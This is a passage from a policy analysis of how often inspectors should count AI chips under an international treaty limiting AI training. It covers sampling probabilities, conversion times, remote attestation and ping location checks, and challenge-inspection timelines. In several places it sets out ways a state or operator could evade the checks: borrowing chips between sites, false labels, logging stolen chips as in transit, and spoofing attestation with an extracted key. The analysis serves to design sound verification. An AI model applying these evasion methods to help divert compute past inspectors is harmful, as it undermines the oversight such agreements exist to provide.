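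### New site, ready site or same site

How soon a violator could finish depends heavily on where the computing takes place. These are the totals for 1,000 H100s and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations:

| Step | New site | Ready site | Same site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | During construction | 1–4 weeks | None |
| Preparing the site and installing | 122 days to 3.6 years | 19–92 days | None |
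| Computing | 29 days | 29 days | 29 days |
| **Total** | **5 months to 3.7 years** | **8 weeks to 5 months** | **1 month** |

The upper figure for a new site comes from data centres hundreds of times larger than a cluster of 1,000 chips needs. A small building should take much less time to build, though secrecy would add delays.

When planning inspections, it is more prudent to assume that the site is ready, just as the IAEA assumes that a state's plutonium workshops are ready in advance. A government planning to divert chips could fit out a building first, when it would have only an electricity connection and some cooling equipment to hide. The conversion time would then begin when the chips left their registered site. With 10,000 chips instead of 1,000, the computing would take only three days, and the fastest total would fall from eight weeks to about four.

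Counting chips does not reveal misuse if the chips stay where they are. An operator with 100,000 registered H100s could assign 1% of them to a secret training run and finish it in a month. Every serial number would still match the register, so closing the balance daily or even hourly would not detect the run.

Detecting this kind of violation requires checks on what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how much computing took place from a data centre's power use, then comparing the estimate with the work the operator declared. They also suggest devices that record the data passing between chips. Both methods still need substantial research before inspectors could rely on them against a determined state. Scher and colleagues mention a simpler restriction, slow network cables, which could keep a cluster from training large models because, with the algorithms of 2025,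 training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. These checks still require an accurate chip count, because inspectors have to know how much computing they need to account for.

A government might also expel the inspectors instead of diverting chips in secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that keeping the chips would let such a government move quickly. They write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They still chose to keep the chips because of their benefits, and they rely on verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty. Their draft treaty would also allow limits on yearly chip production, to prevent countries from stockpiling chips before withdrawing.

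### Running models that already exist

The diverter can use the chips to run a model that someone has already trained, without training a new one, and so benefits from the first day of operation. Operation could begin less than four weeks after the diversion if the chips move to a site that is ready for them, and there is no delay if they stay at the same site.

The benefit grows with the number of chips and the number of days they run. A thousand chips provide 30,000 chip-days in a month and 90,000 in three months, and no threshold separates a harmless amount from a dangerous one. An agreement to restrict this use would need a significant quantity measured in chip-days.

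The draft treaty concentrates on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that an agreement would also have to control the running of models once AI could automate a substantial part of AI research. AI is closer to doing this in late 2026. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the work of improving algorithms, even if training runs do not become much larger.

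### Do small diversions matter?

The loss of 1,000 chips is arguably too small to worry about. Customers had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and 1,000 chips are less than 0.01% of that. Thirteen large American data centres alone held about 2.5 million. The declared stock is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A developer with 100,000 H100s can do as much computing in seven hours as the thief can do with 1,000 in a month.

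This argument is convincing if legitimate developers are free to keep improving their models. By the time the thief had trained a model on 1,000 chips, anyone could probably rent a better one. A government trying to catch up with the leading developers would need many times more chips, which is why CNAS set its detection target at 10,000.

Under an agreement to halt progress, the comparison with declared stocks matters much less, because the registered chips are no longer training better models. Scher and colleagues make this point in answer to a similar objection, that new chips will soon greatly outnumber existing ones, so there is no need to track down the existing ones. They argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

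The number of diverted chips that would be dangerous is uncertain. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train its V3 model, three times the draft treaty's limit, and anyone can download the model. A thief who spent a month training a model on 1,000 H100s with 2025 methods would probably get a worse model than those already available for free. Scher and colleagues set the limit that low partly to allow for improvements in algorithms, so how much a small diversion matters depends largely on whether the treaty can slow those improvements.

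## What is gained and lost by counting chips more often?

With plutonium, testing the balance at every closing gives earlier warning of a sudden theft, but Avenhaus and Frick proved that it lowers the guaranteed chance of detecting a loss by the end of the year. With chips, this drawback almost disappears if the register is accurate and inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake. It returns when chips are in transit or their records arrive late.

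### Spreading the same checks over the year

In a large data centre, inspectors would probably check only a sample of the chips. They would draw serial numbers at random from the register and go to see whether each chip is where it should be. The IAEA plans its sampling in a similar way, and *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, describes the method. The chance of detecting a theft depends on how likely inspectors are to select an affected item and to recognise that something is wrong with it.

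Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips, a thief has taken 1,000 of them, and the inspectors can afford about 3,000 checks a year. Each check has a 1% chance of landing on a missing chip. If the inspectors always recognise one, the chance that n checks find the theft is close to:

**detection probability = 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>**

With all 3,000 checks in one yearly visit, the chance of missing the theft is less than one in ten trillion. But a theft the day after the visit would go unnoticed for a year. Weekly samples of 58 chips use the same number of checks over the year. The first sample after the theft has a 44% chance of finding it, and the first four together have a 90% chance.

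| Schedule | Chips checked each time | Chance that one sample finds the theft | Average delay | Days until a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3,000 | Almost 100% | 183 days | 365 |
| Quarterly | 750 | Over 99.9% | 46 days | 91 |
| Monthly | 250 | 92% | 18 days | 61 |
| Weekly | 58 | 44% | 12 days | 42 |
| Daily | 8 | 8% | 12 days | 38 |

The average delay is for a theft at a random time, and the last column gives the worst case, a theft just after a sample.

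Moving from yearly to monthly samples brings most of the gain, and daily samples are hardly better than weekly ones. Inspectors need 100 checks on average to find a missing chip, which takes 12 days at 3,000 checks a year, however they divide them up. To find the theft sooner, they would have to make more checks a year.

More checks are also the only way to detect smaller thefts reliably. If 100 chips are missing instead of 1,000, each weekly sample has a 6% chance of finding the loss, and the cumulative chance takes about a year to reach 95%.

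### Why splitting the sample costs so little

At a plutonium plant, a sudden theft in March shows up in the March balance but not in the April balance, which starts from the reduced stock. A chip register keeps the serial number of a missing chip until someone explains its absence, so every later sample is another chance to detect the loss. Inspectors would lose this advantage if they accepted the stock they had counted as the new starting point without following up the missing numbers.

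An honest operator with a correct register won't fail a check by chance, so inspectors have no alarm threshold to raise as the number of checks grows. The one small drawback of splitting a year's sample into weekly samples is that they sometimes include the same chip twice. For a theft of 100 chips, this lowers the chance of detection over the year by about 0.2 percentage points.

Another advantage of chips over plutonium is that a thief can only take whole ones. With plutonium, a thief can take a little from each of many containers, so that measurement error hides each shortfall. Bevill and colleagues therefore have to search for the number of containers that makes detection least likely.

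A chip thief can still choose where to steal. In one of Bevill and colleagues' examples, a hypothetical enrichment plant stores three kinds of uranium in cylinders. The chance of detection is lowest, at 11%, when the thief takes about a fifth of the amount needed from one kind and the rest from another. Two data centres with 50,000 chips each would have the same problem if inspectors made 50 checks a week at the convenient one and eight at the other. A theft of 1,000 chips from the site with eight checks would have a 15% chance of detection in the first week, against 44% if inspectors made 29 checks at each site.

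### Borrowed chips, false labels and unregistered stock

An operator with two sites may be able to show inspectors the same chips twice. Suppose each site should hold 50,000 chips, but the operator has diverted 1,000 from the second. Inspectors visit the first site on Monday and the second on Thursday. At each site, they pick positions in the server room, read the serial numbers, and look them up in the company's register. If the operator moves 1,000 chips from the first site to the second on Wednesday, each room looks full when inspected and every number is on the register. With 29 checks at each site, the chance that the inspectors see the same chip at both is about one in 3,000.

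The simplest defence against borrowed chips is a register that ties each chip to a building. Inspectors can then choose serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips at each site, instead of starting with the chips in the room. Borrowed chips have the wrong serial numbers, so they do not help the operator unless someone also changes the labels.

Counting at both sites at the same time defeats borrowing even if the register gives only a company total, but it needs a lot of people on one day. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that the IAEA's inspectors cover more than 1,300 facilities, which works out at only two or three verification activities a year for each. A same-day count at 100 data centres would need 100 teams. Inspectors could instead pick two or three of an operator's sites at random and arrive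 at all of them without warning, or forbid moving chips until they had finished at every site.

More frequent counts also make borrowing harder to keep up. The operator has to move the chips once a year if counts are annual, but every week if they are weekly. Each journey needs vehicles and staff and may leave traces in the records.

Watching the exits is an alternative to counting more often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Thirty inspectors is a large team for one site, though cameras could do part of the work at a data centre.

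False labels, like those alleged in the Super Micro case, make inspectors less likely to notice that a chip is missing. If inspectors recognise only one fake in ten, the chance that a weekly sample finds the 1,000-chip theft falls from 44% to 6%. At that rate, they would have to check 580 chips to do as well as they would with 58 thorough checks. If they recognise no fakes, checking more chips doesn't help.

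Any such sample misses unregistered chips, and this gap can be large. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire 2026) describes the current case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed reportedly went on Nvidia's internal "do not sell" list in June 2025 but kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. When US senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 how many chips Megaspeed had received, he gave no figure. Without that number there is no book inventory, so a weekly count at Megaspeed's known sites could not have shown whether any chips were missing. To find unregistered chips, governments would need other methods, such as the infrared satellite images and electricity data that Wasil and colleagues discuss.

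### Chips on the road

The plutonium problem returns with chips that are on their way somewhere. Suppose a manufacturer ships 10,000 chips a week and each shipment takes two weeks to arrive. On any given day, 20,000 chips have left the factory but have not reached a data centre. Inspectors who close the balance that day cannot find them at either end and have to rely on the shipping papers. The number is the same however often they close the balance, but its share of the flow varies greatly:

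| Balance interval | Chips shipped in the interval | Chips in transit at the closing | Share of the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 10,000 | 20,000 | 200% |
| Four weeks | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 13 weeks | 130,000 | 20,000 | 15% |
| One year | 520,000 | 20,000 | 4% |

The error in measuring the tanks at the Karlsruhe reference plant had a similar effect, because it did not shrink with the interval either.

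Delays make the comparison worse. If a customs office holds everything for two extra days, about 2,900 more chips than usual are in transit when the balance closes, almost three times as many as in the theft above. That is about half a per cent of the flow in a yearly balance, but 29% in a weekly one.

Serial numbers help, because inspectors can cross off each chip when it arrives. A chip that left on 1 March should arrive by 15 March, and one that doesn't needs an explanation. But a thief can record a stolen chip as shipped and gain two weeks, plus any time inspectors allow for delays. If inspectors allow another ten days, the thief has 24 days before they ask questions. Faster shipping or a seal on each crate, checked on arrival, might shorten that time, but daily closings would not.

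Chips can also spend much more than two weeks between factory and data centre. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. A balance that covered only data centres would leave all 600,000 out of the closing stock. Treating such a warehouse as its own balance area would fix this, and inspectors could count and seal crates there without interrupting any computing.

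### Late records and unexplained failures

Trade records show how the balance interval affects what a discrepancy means. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Goods that left before a closing date and arrived after it cannot explain much of this gap. At the average rate of Chinese imports over those two years, a two-week shipping delay would account for about $73 million, or 2% of the gap. In a single month, the same delay could shift almost half of the imports into the next month's figures. A monthly comparison would give earlier warnings but many more false ones. Even over two years, smuggling isn't the only possible explanation, because two countries may classify or value the same goods differently.

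Inside a data centre, false alarms come mostly from ordinary maintenance. A technician removes a failed chip and records the change a week later, or staff are late to record a transfer between buildings. Suppose there are 100 such cases a week among the 100,000 chips, and each takes two weeks to correct. The register would then list the wrong location for 200 chips at any moment, even with no theft.

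A weekly sample of 58 would include one of these cases about six times a year, which a few staff could easily investigate. A full comparison every week is much more work, because it would find all 5,200 cases over the year, while a full yearly comparison would find only the 200 open on the closing day. If each case takes an hour to resolve, the weekly comparisons need two to three full-time staff, and the yearly one needs about five weeks of one person's time.

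Inspectors who didn't want to investigate every discrepancy could act only when two turned up in the same weekly sample. False alarms would fall to about one every three years, but the chance of detecting the 1,000-chip theft within four weeks would also fall, from 90% to about 49%. Plutonium accountancy has the same tradeoff between sensitivity and false alarms, though for chips it comes from the quality of the records rather than the instruments. A chip inspector, unlike a plutonium inspector, can avoid the tradeoff by paying to investigate every discrepancy.

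Another way to save work is to wait two weeks before investigating a discrepancy, and investigate only those that remain. Most innocent discrepancies would be resolved by then, but a thief would also have two weeks before anyone investigated. Faster record-keeping helps more. If staff corrected every entry within a day, only about 14 chips at any time would not be where the records list them.

### How chips can report their own presence

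If chips could confirm their presence over the internet, an inspectorate could check every connected chip daily without sending anyone. Such a check combines a signed message, which shows that a genuine chip is responding, with a measurement of the response time, which limits how far away the chip can be.

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is the main product of this kind in 2026. NVIDIA describes the signed check as follows:

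1. The operator of a data centre installs a small program on each server.
2. The program collects measurements of the chip's built-in software and settings, signed with certificates stored on the chip.
3. The program sends them to Nvidia, where a verification service compares them with the values that an untampered chip should give.
4. The service returns a pass or a fail, which the operator can see in its inventory. The check runs daily or on demand.

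The signature shows that the chip is present now only if the verifier also includes a fresh random number in each request. Otherwise someone could replay an old answer.

The location check, usually called a ping, relies on the speed of light. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 km away. An answer from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. An operator can delay an answer to make a chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank paper from 2024, recommended this method for export controls because it is harder to fake than GPS, though less precise. The paper also proposed combining it with a central register of chips.

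That precision suits export controls better than an international agreement. A US official mainly wants to know whether a chip sold to Singapore is in China. Inspectors under an agreement would also need to know whether a chip had moved from a declared data centre to a secret one 50 km away in the same country. That move changes the delay by half a millisecond, which ordinary variations in network traffic can easily hide. An Nvidia official quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* said the company's method is about as precise as other internet-based location services.

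### Products and rules in 2026

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia presented the requirement as a measure against smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It will also appoint a compliance chief who reports to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*) and send inspectors to check sites in person (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

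This is a company's condition of sale, not a legal duty like the one the Chip Security Act would create. McGuire explains that export rules issued on 16 November require licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Licensing puts more shipments on record but doesn't check where the chips are afterwards.

Fleet Intelligence still covers only a small part of the world's chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) puts its coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The signed check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older H100s and H200s but can't verify them this way.

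The practical objections to location tracking have weakened since *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a May 2025 article in Tech Policy Press, called real-time tracking infeasible at scale. Nvidia now offers a version of it free to anyone who owns, operates or rents its data-centre chips. The article's other objection still holds. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases.

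### What an answer proves

A valid answer proves that something holding the chip's secret key responded at a certain time from within a certain distance. If someone extracts the key, a small device in the declared data centre could answer while the chip is used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem with remote location checks.

The answers do not prove that every chip is in the system, because Fleet Intelligence shows only the machines on which an operator has installed the program. Verifiers can notice missing chips only if they have an independent list of what the operator should own, for example from factory and sales records.

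A missing response to a ping is also hard to interpret. The chip may have failed or lost its network connection, or it may be in a crate or running in a hidden data centre with no connection. Failing to respond doesn't stop a chip from computing. The Chip Security Act would not change this, since its text, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, rules out reading it as a requirement for a kill switch. Pings also can't track chips during shipping and storage, when the chips have no power. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* counts this as the method's main gap in coverage.

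A daily round of signed answers is therefore closer to updating the book inventory than to taking a physical one. It is better evidence than an operator's own entry, because a valid signature requires the chip's key. But the balance remains open for any chip that doesn't respond or whose key someone might have copied. Like the running total at La Hague, the daily answers still need an occasional physical check.

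The two kinds of check work much better together. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 chips normally don't answer, and a theft of 1,000 raises that to 1,500. Inspectors who visit only the silent chips have a two-in-three chance of finding an empty place on each visit, and a 99.6% chance of finding at least one in five visits. If they didn't know which chips were silent, they would need about 550 random checks to reach the same probability. Even with the answers, they would have to check some of the chips that did answer at random, in case the answers were false.

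*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends using pings first, then video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, in which international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. For an AI treaty, they propose continuous monitoring as the main layer and on-site inspection as the backup.

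### Cost and disruption

Remote checks are cheap. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared it with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. According to Tavenner's interview with one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than the delay-based system. Of the five kinds of method the researchers reviewed, only pings and physical inspections met their criteria, including security, while video inspections, chips sent in by post and inventory software did not. The researchers still wanted inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

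A full physical count takes a lot of staff time, but the staff cost little compared with the chips. If reading one serial number takes a minute, counting 100,000 chips takes about 1,700 hours, so repeating the count every week would require 42 full-time staff. At the $80,000 to $130,000 a year that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for international inspectors, the staff would cost $3.4 million to $5.5 million a year. The chips, at about $31,000 each, would have cost $3.1 billion. Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry about recruiting AI engineers, who may earn $500,000 to $3 million, but inspectors do not need those skills to read serial numbers.

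The operator would probably lose more than the inspectorate would spend. Suppose staff must take each server out of service for two hours so that inspectors can read the labels. A full count every week would then use up 1.2% of the data centre's computing time, worth about $9 million a year if the chips last four years. A weekly sample of 58 chips would use up less than 0.01%.

Inspecting even a small sample can disrupt a large training run, because thousands of chips work in step and stopping one server may interrupt them all. Inspectors could wait for planned maintenance, but then the operator would know when they were coming. Signed answers avoid this conflict for most chips, because the program collects them while the server runs.

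### Confidentiality

Operators may object more to physical inspectors seeing the inside of a data centre than to the lost time. Scher and Thiergart count it as an advantage that remote checks need no access to the building and may reveal only a chip's general location.

However, frequent reports can reveal more than the number of chips. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power, temperature, errors and how heavily each chip is working. A daily record of activity could show a competitor or a foreign government when a large training run began and how long it lasted, whereas a yearly stock figure reveals little about a company's plans. Under an agreement, it would be safer for each report to contain only the chip's identity, the time and a pass or fail result. Nvidia has published Fleet Intelligence's source code, so operators can check what data it sends.

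Who receives the reports also matters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says companies would keep location data to themselves unless there was evidence of diversion. That would protect customers from routine government surveillance, but it would also let the seller decide what looks suspicious. McGuire thinks the Megaspeed affair shows the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies.

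The seller's role is a bigger obstacle between rival governments. Nvidia issues the keys, holds the reference values and runs the service that returns a pass or fail. China would have to trust an American company's verdict on Chinese data centres, and the United States would face the same problem with Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification that relies on features built into chips. Both sides could vet the separate monitoring devices they also propose. Until those devices are ready, governments that distrust each other's chipmakers would have to rely mainly on in-person inspections.

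## What balance interval follows for different kinds of chip holdings?

Counting chips can help stop a prohibited training run only if governments have time to act before the run ends. Suppose someone diverts 1,000 chips just after inspectors have closed a balance. The loss goes unnoticed until the next closing, a full interval later. As with plutonium, inspectors then have to report it and rule out an innocent explanation, and governments have to respond. In the worst case, therefore:

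**balance interval + reporting delay + time to resolve + time to respond ≤ conversion time**

Conversion time covers everything from moving the chips to finishing the computation.

If the thief acts at a random time and the next closing is certain to reveal the loss, the average time to detection is half the interval. But a thief who knows the schedule can act the day after a count, so planning on the average would be unwise. Unannounced dates remove that advantage. With one count on a random day in every 12-day period, the gap never exceeds 23 days and the thief can't predict it, but inspectors have to visit twice as often as on a fixed 24-day schedule.

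A count that covers only a sample may miss the theft. If each closing reveals it with probability p, inspectors need m closings for a 95% chance of detection, where m is the smallest whole number that makes (1 − p)<sup>m</sup> no more than 0.05. The first term of the rule then becomes m times the balance interval. The 58-chip samples in the previous section each had a 44% chance of finding a theft of 1,000 chips out of 100,000, so m is 6. Where the rule allows 24 days for a count that is certain to find the loss, inspectors would have to take one of these samples every four days. One sample of about 300 chips every 24 days would do equally well. The number of checks within the available time is approximately:

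**checks needed ≈ 3 × chips on the register ÷ chips in a significant quantity**

The 3 comes from the 95% target. For plutonium, Avenhaus and Frick proposed fixing a minimum detection probability and taking as many inventories as that minimum allowed. Chip inspectors can reach the minimum by enlarging the sample, so the deadline alone can determine the interval.

### Three cases

The following cases assume 7 days to report a result, 14 to resolve a discrepancy and 14 to respond, or 35 days in all. The thief has 1,000 H100s and wants to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which takes 29 days.

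| Where the computing happens | Moving and installing | Conversion time | Longest balance interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site that takes a month to reach and equip | 30 days | 59 days | 24 days |
| A ready site nearby | 3 days | 32 days | None (3 days too short) |
| The registered data centre | 0 days | 29 days | Counting cannot help |

Thirty days is close to the earlier low estimate for a ready site, which was one week for shipping and 19 days for installation. Three days is much more pessimistic, because it assumes that the thief moves whole servers across a city to a building that already has the racks, power and network cables.

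In the three-day case, even continuous counting would be too slow with the assumed delays. If resolving and responding still take 28 days, the interval and the reporting delay can total at most four days. Daily counts with results the next day would use two of those four days.

Counting chips cannot reveal that an operator is misusing registered chips without moving them. Inspectors have to monitor what the chips are doing, and the same delays apply. If resolving and responding take 28 days, inspectors would have to detect and report a 29-day run within a day of its start. It would be better to stop the chips first and settle the dispute afterwards. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow this, because it requires operators to power off any hardware that inspectors cannot adequately verify. This does not help with stolen chips, which inspectors would have to find before they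 could be switched off.

Larger thefts leave less time. With 30 days for moving and installing, 2,000 chips would finish the run in about two weeks, and the longest interval would fall to nine days. Above about 5,800 chips, no interval is short enough. A theft of that size is easier to find in a sample and harder to explain as a clerical error, so inspectors could probably resolve it in less than 14 days, but they would still need a faster response.

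The rule also shows how much protection existing proposals give. A 90-day interval, like the one for registers in the draft treaty, is short enough only if conversion takes at least 125 days. If moving and installing the chips takes 30 of those days, the interval works only for thefts of up to about 300 chips. The half-yearly reports that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes would work only for thefts of up to about 155. The draft treaty would also give inspectors continuous access to the chips, so it would not depend on its registers alone.

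### Are the assumed delays realistic?

Reporting within seven days is faster than ordinary nuclear practice, in which the IAEA usually reports inspection results to the state within 60 days. Chip inspectors have no laboratory samples to wait for, so a week seems achievable.

For resolving a discrepancy, a useful comparison is the challenge inspection, which a member of a treaty can request at short notice when it suspects another member of cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets a time limit for each step:

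| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The inspected state learns which site is involved | At least 12 hours before inspectors enter the country |
| Inspectors reach the site's perimeter | 36 hours after entry |
| Inspectors get access inside | 108 hours after entry |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more |
| Inspectors submit a preliminary report | 72 hours after their return |

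With the minimum notice, these limits add up to 11½ days, plus the journey home. At most kinds of declared site, inspectors get inside much sooner, so the total is about eight days. Fourteen days is therefore realistic if governments will act on a preliminary report. The draft final report may not be ready until 20 days after the inspection, about four weeks after the first notice.

Some of these rules would work poorly for chips. The inspected state doesn't have to start recording departing vehicles until 12 hours after the inspectors enter the country, which gives a thief at least a day to remove evidence. Inspectors also have no right to search departing staff or their private cars. That gap is minor when the evidence is a chemical reactor, but it matters more for AI chips because they fit in a car.

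Scher and colleagues shortened the timetable because AI changes quickly. A government would have to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. If the concern remained, inspectors would get access within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. With 84 hours for the inspection, these steps take up to 9½ days, which leaves 4½ of the assumed 14 for making the decision. But the draft sets no deadline for that decision, and the United States and China would both have to agree to it, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, so inspectors could not use them for routine discrepancies.

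Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that challenge inspections have tended to go unused when a powerful state protects the suspect. They propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in the monitoring data would start an inspection without any government having to accuse anyone. For a chip balance, the trigger could be a set count of serial numbers still missing after a fixed period.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the JCPOA, is a less encouraging example. When Iran and the IAEA disagreed over access to an undeclared site, the procedure could take 24 days. The last three were for carrying out the decision, according to Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* The JCPOA's *Joint Commission* annex required the commission that oversaw the agreement to meet within three days of an urgent request, so most of the 24 days were for negotiation, not for arranging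 meetings.

A wider dispute could take much longer. The commission had 15 days, foreign ministers or an advisory board had another 15, and the commission then had five more days to consider the board's opinion. If the complaint went to the United Nations Security Council, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

| Source of the time limits | Time to resolve | Time to respond | Longest interval in the 59-day case |
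|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions above | 14 days | 14 days | 24 days |
| Chemical weapons treaty, preliminary report | 11½ days plus travel | 14 days (assumed) | Up to 26 days |
| Draft AI treaty | 9½ days plus the decision to inspect | 14 days (assumed) | Up to 28 days |
| Iran agreement, access to a site | 24 days plus the inspection | 14 days (assumed) | Up to 14 days |
| Iran agreement, full dispute | 35 days | 30 days | None |

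Governments could also extend the time limits. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* records that Britain, France and Germany started the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020. The parties extended its first stage on 23 January, then extended it indefinitely on 4 February. A chip agreement that allowed such extensions could not guarantee any balance interval.

The 14 days for responding are the hardest to defend. The Iran agreement allowed 30 days just to restore sanctions, and sanctions would not stop the chips from being used. Inspectors who find 1,000 chips missing also don't know where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s is well below 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or supermarket.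 If investigators cannot find the site in time, the response has to put pressure on the government responsible, for example by suspending its imports of new chips. Fourteen days is plausible for such a measure if governments have agreed on it in advance.

### Intervals for each kind of holding

The suggested intervals below use the same 35 days of delays except where the text gives shorter ones.

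| Holding | Suggested interval | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished chips in factories | 24 days | Few other plants can finish them |
| Finished chips at packaging plants | 1 day | A chip that never enters the register will not be missed later |
| Shipments | On arrival, or the day after the due date | The length of the journey |
| Warehouses | 14 days, with seals and cameras in between | The seals are reliable |
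| Large data centres | 24 days, or 3 if a ready site may be nearby | How soon stolen chips could be running again |
| Small or scattered owners | 24 days for a joint sample, 90 days for each owner's register | Whether scattered chips can train one model |

**Chip factories and packaging plants.** The silicon inside an AI chip leaves the factory unfinished and cannot be used until a packaging plant joins it to special memory, which only three companies make. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates this kind of packaging and that no alternative matches its scale or quality. A thief would therefore need longer to make use of unfinished chips than finished ones, just as spent fuel takes longer than separated plutonium to turn into a bomb. The 24-day interval should leave some margin, though less in a country with its own packaging industry.

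Finished chips need much closer attention because a plant that ships 10,000 a week produces a significant quantity every 17 hours. If someone removes chips before staff enter their serial numbers, checking the register later won't reveal the loss. The plant should therefore reconcile the silicon and memory it receives with its finished and rejected chips every day. Scher and Thiergart recommend continuous monitoring of factories, including inventory audits and interviews with employees, to check their real capacity and detect unauthorised production. Inspectors could also monitor vehicles leaving the plant. Under the 1987 missile treaty, they could weigh vehicles leaving a factory and sometimes X-ray them.

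**Shipments.** The easiest approach is to treat each shipment as its own small balance, which closes when the crates arrive. For the two-week journey in the previous section, with ten days' allowance for delays, the interval would be 24 days, exactly the limit in the first case. Sending the chips by air and investigating one day after the due date could cut the interval to less than a week. The due date would be known in advance because the draft treaty requires 14 days' notice of every transfer.

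Chips in warehouses are already packed for transport. With one week for shipping, 19 days for installing and 29 for computing, the rule allows a 20-day interval, so a 14-day interval leaves a small margin. Checking seals is quick, but inspectors should also open some crates, because the Super Micro case involved replica servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a system from nuclear safeguards that could monitor the chips between visits. It combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around stored items, so someone who faked the video would also have to fake the laser data.

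**Large data centres.** At a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 300 every 24 days. If a ready site might be nearby, they would need to check 300 every three days and report the result within a day. Reading the serial numbers of about 100 chips a day would take less than two hours. If each check took an eight-chip server out of service for two hours, the site would lose less than 0.1% of its computing time. Inspectors already stationed there to monitor chip use could do this easily, but a visiting team could not. Daily signed responses from the chips would reduce the work further, as long as inspectors kept checking some of the chips in person.

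**Small or scattered owners.** An owner with 100 H100s would need 9½ months to reach the draft treaty's limit for a new model, so a 90-day register would be enough for this limit, and counting the chips every 24 days would be excessive. The risk is that one buyer collects 100 chips from each of ten owners, or that the owners train a model together over a network. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes the worst-case assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. In that case, inspectors should treat all the small owners' chips as one large holding and sample from the combined total.

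The limit on further training of an existing model is stricter. A hundred H100s could reach it in 29 days, so the 24-day interval would apply to a single owner of that size. Detecting the loss of 100 chips would also require a sample ten times as large.

Because visiting hundreds of small sites would be slow, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests random return requests. The inspectorate picks a serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby embassy or trade office. The office checks the chip and sends it back. The short deadline makes it difficult to fetch a chip from abroad.

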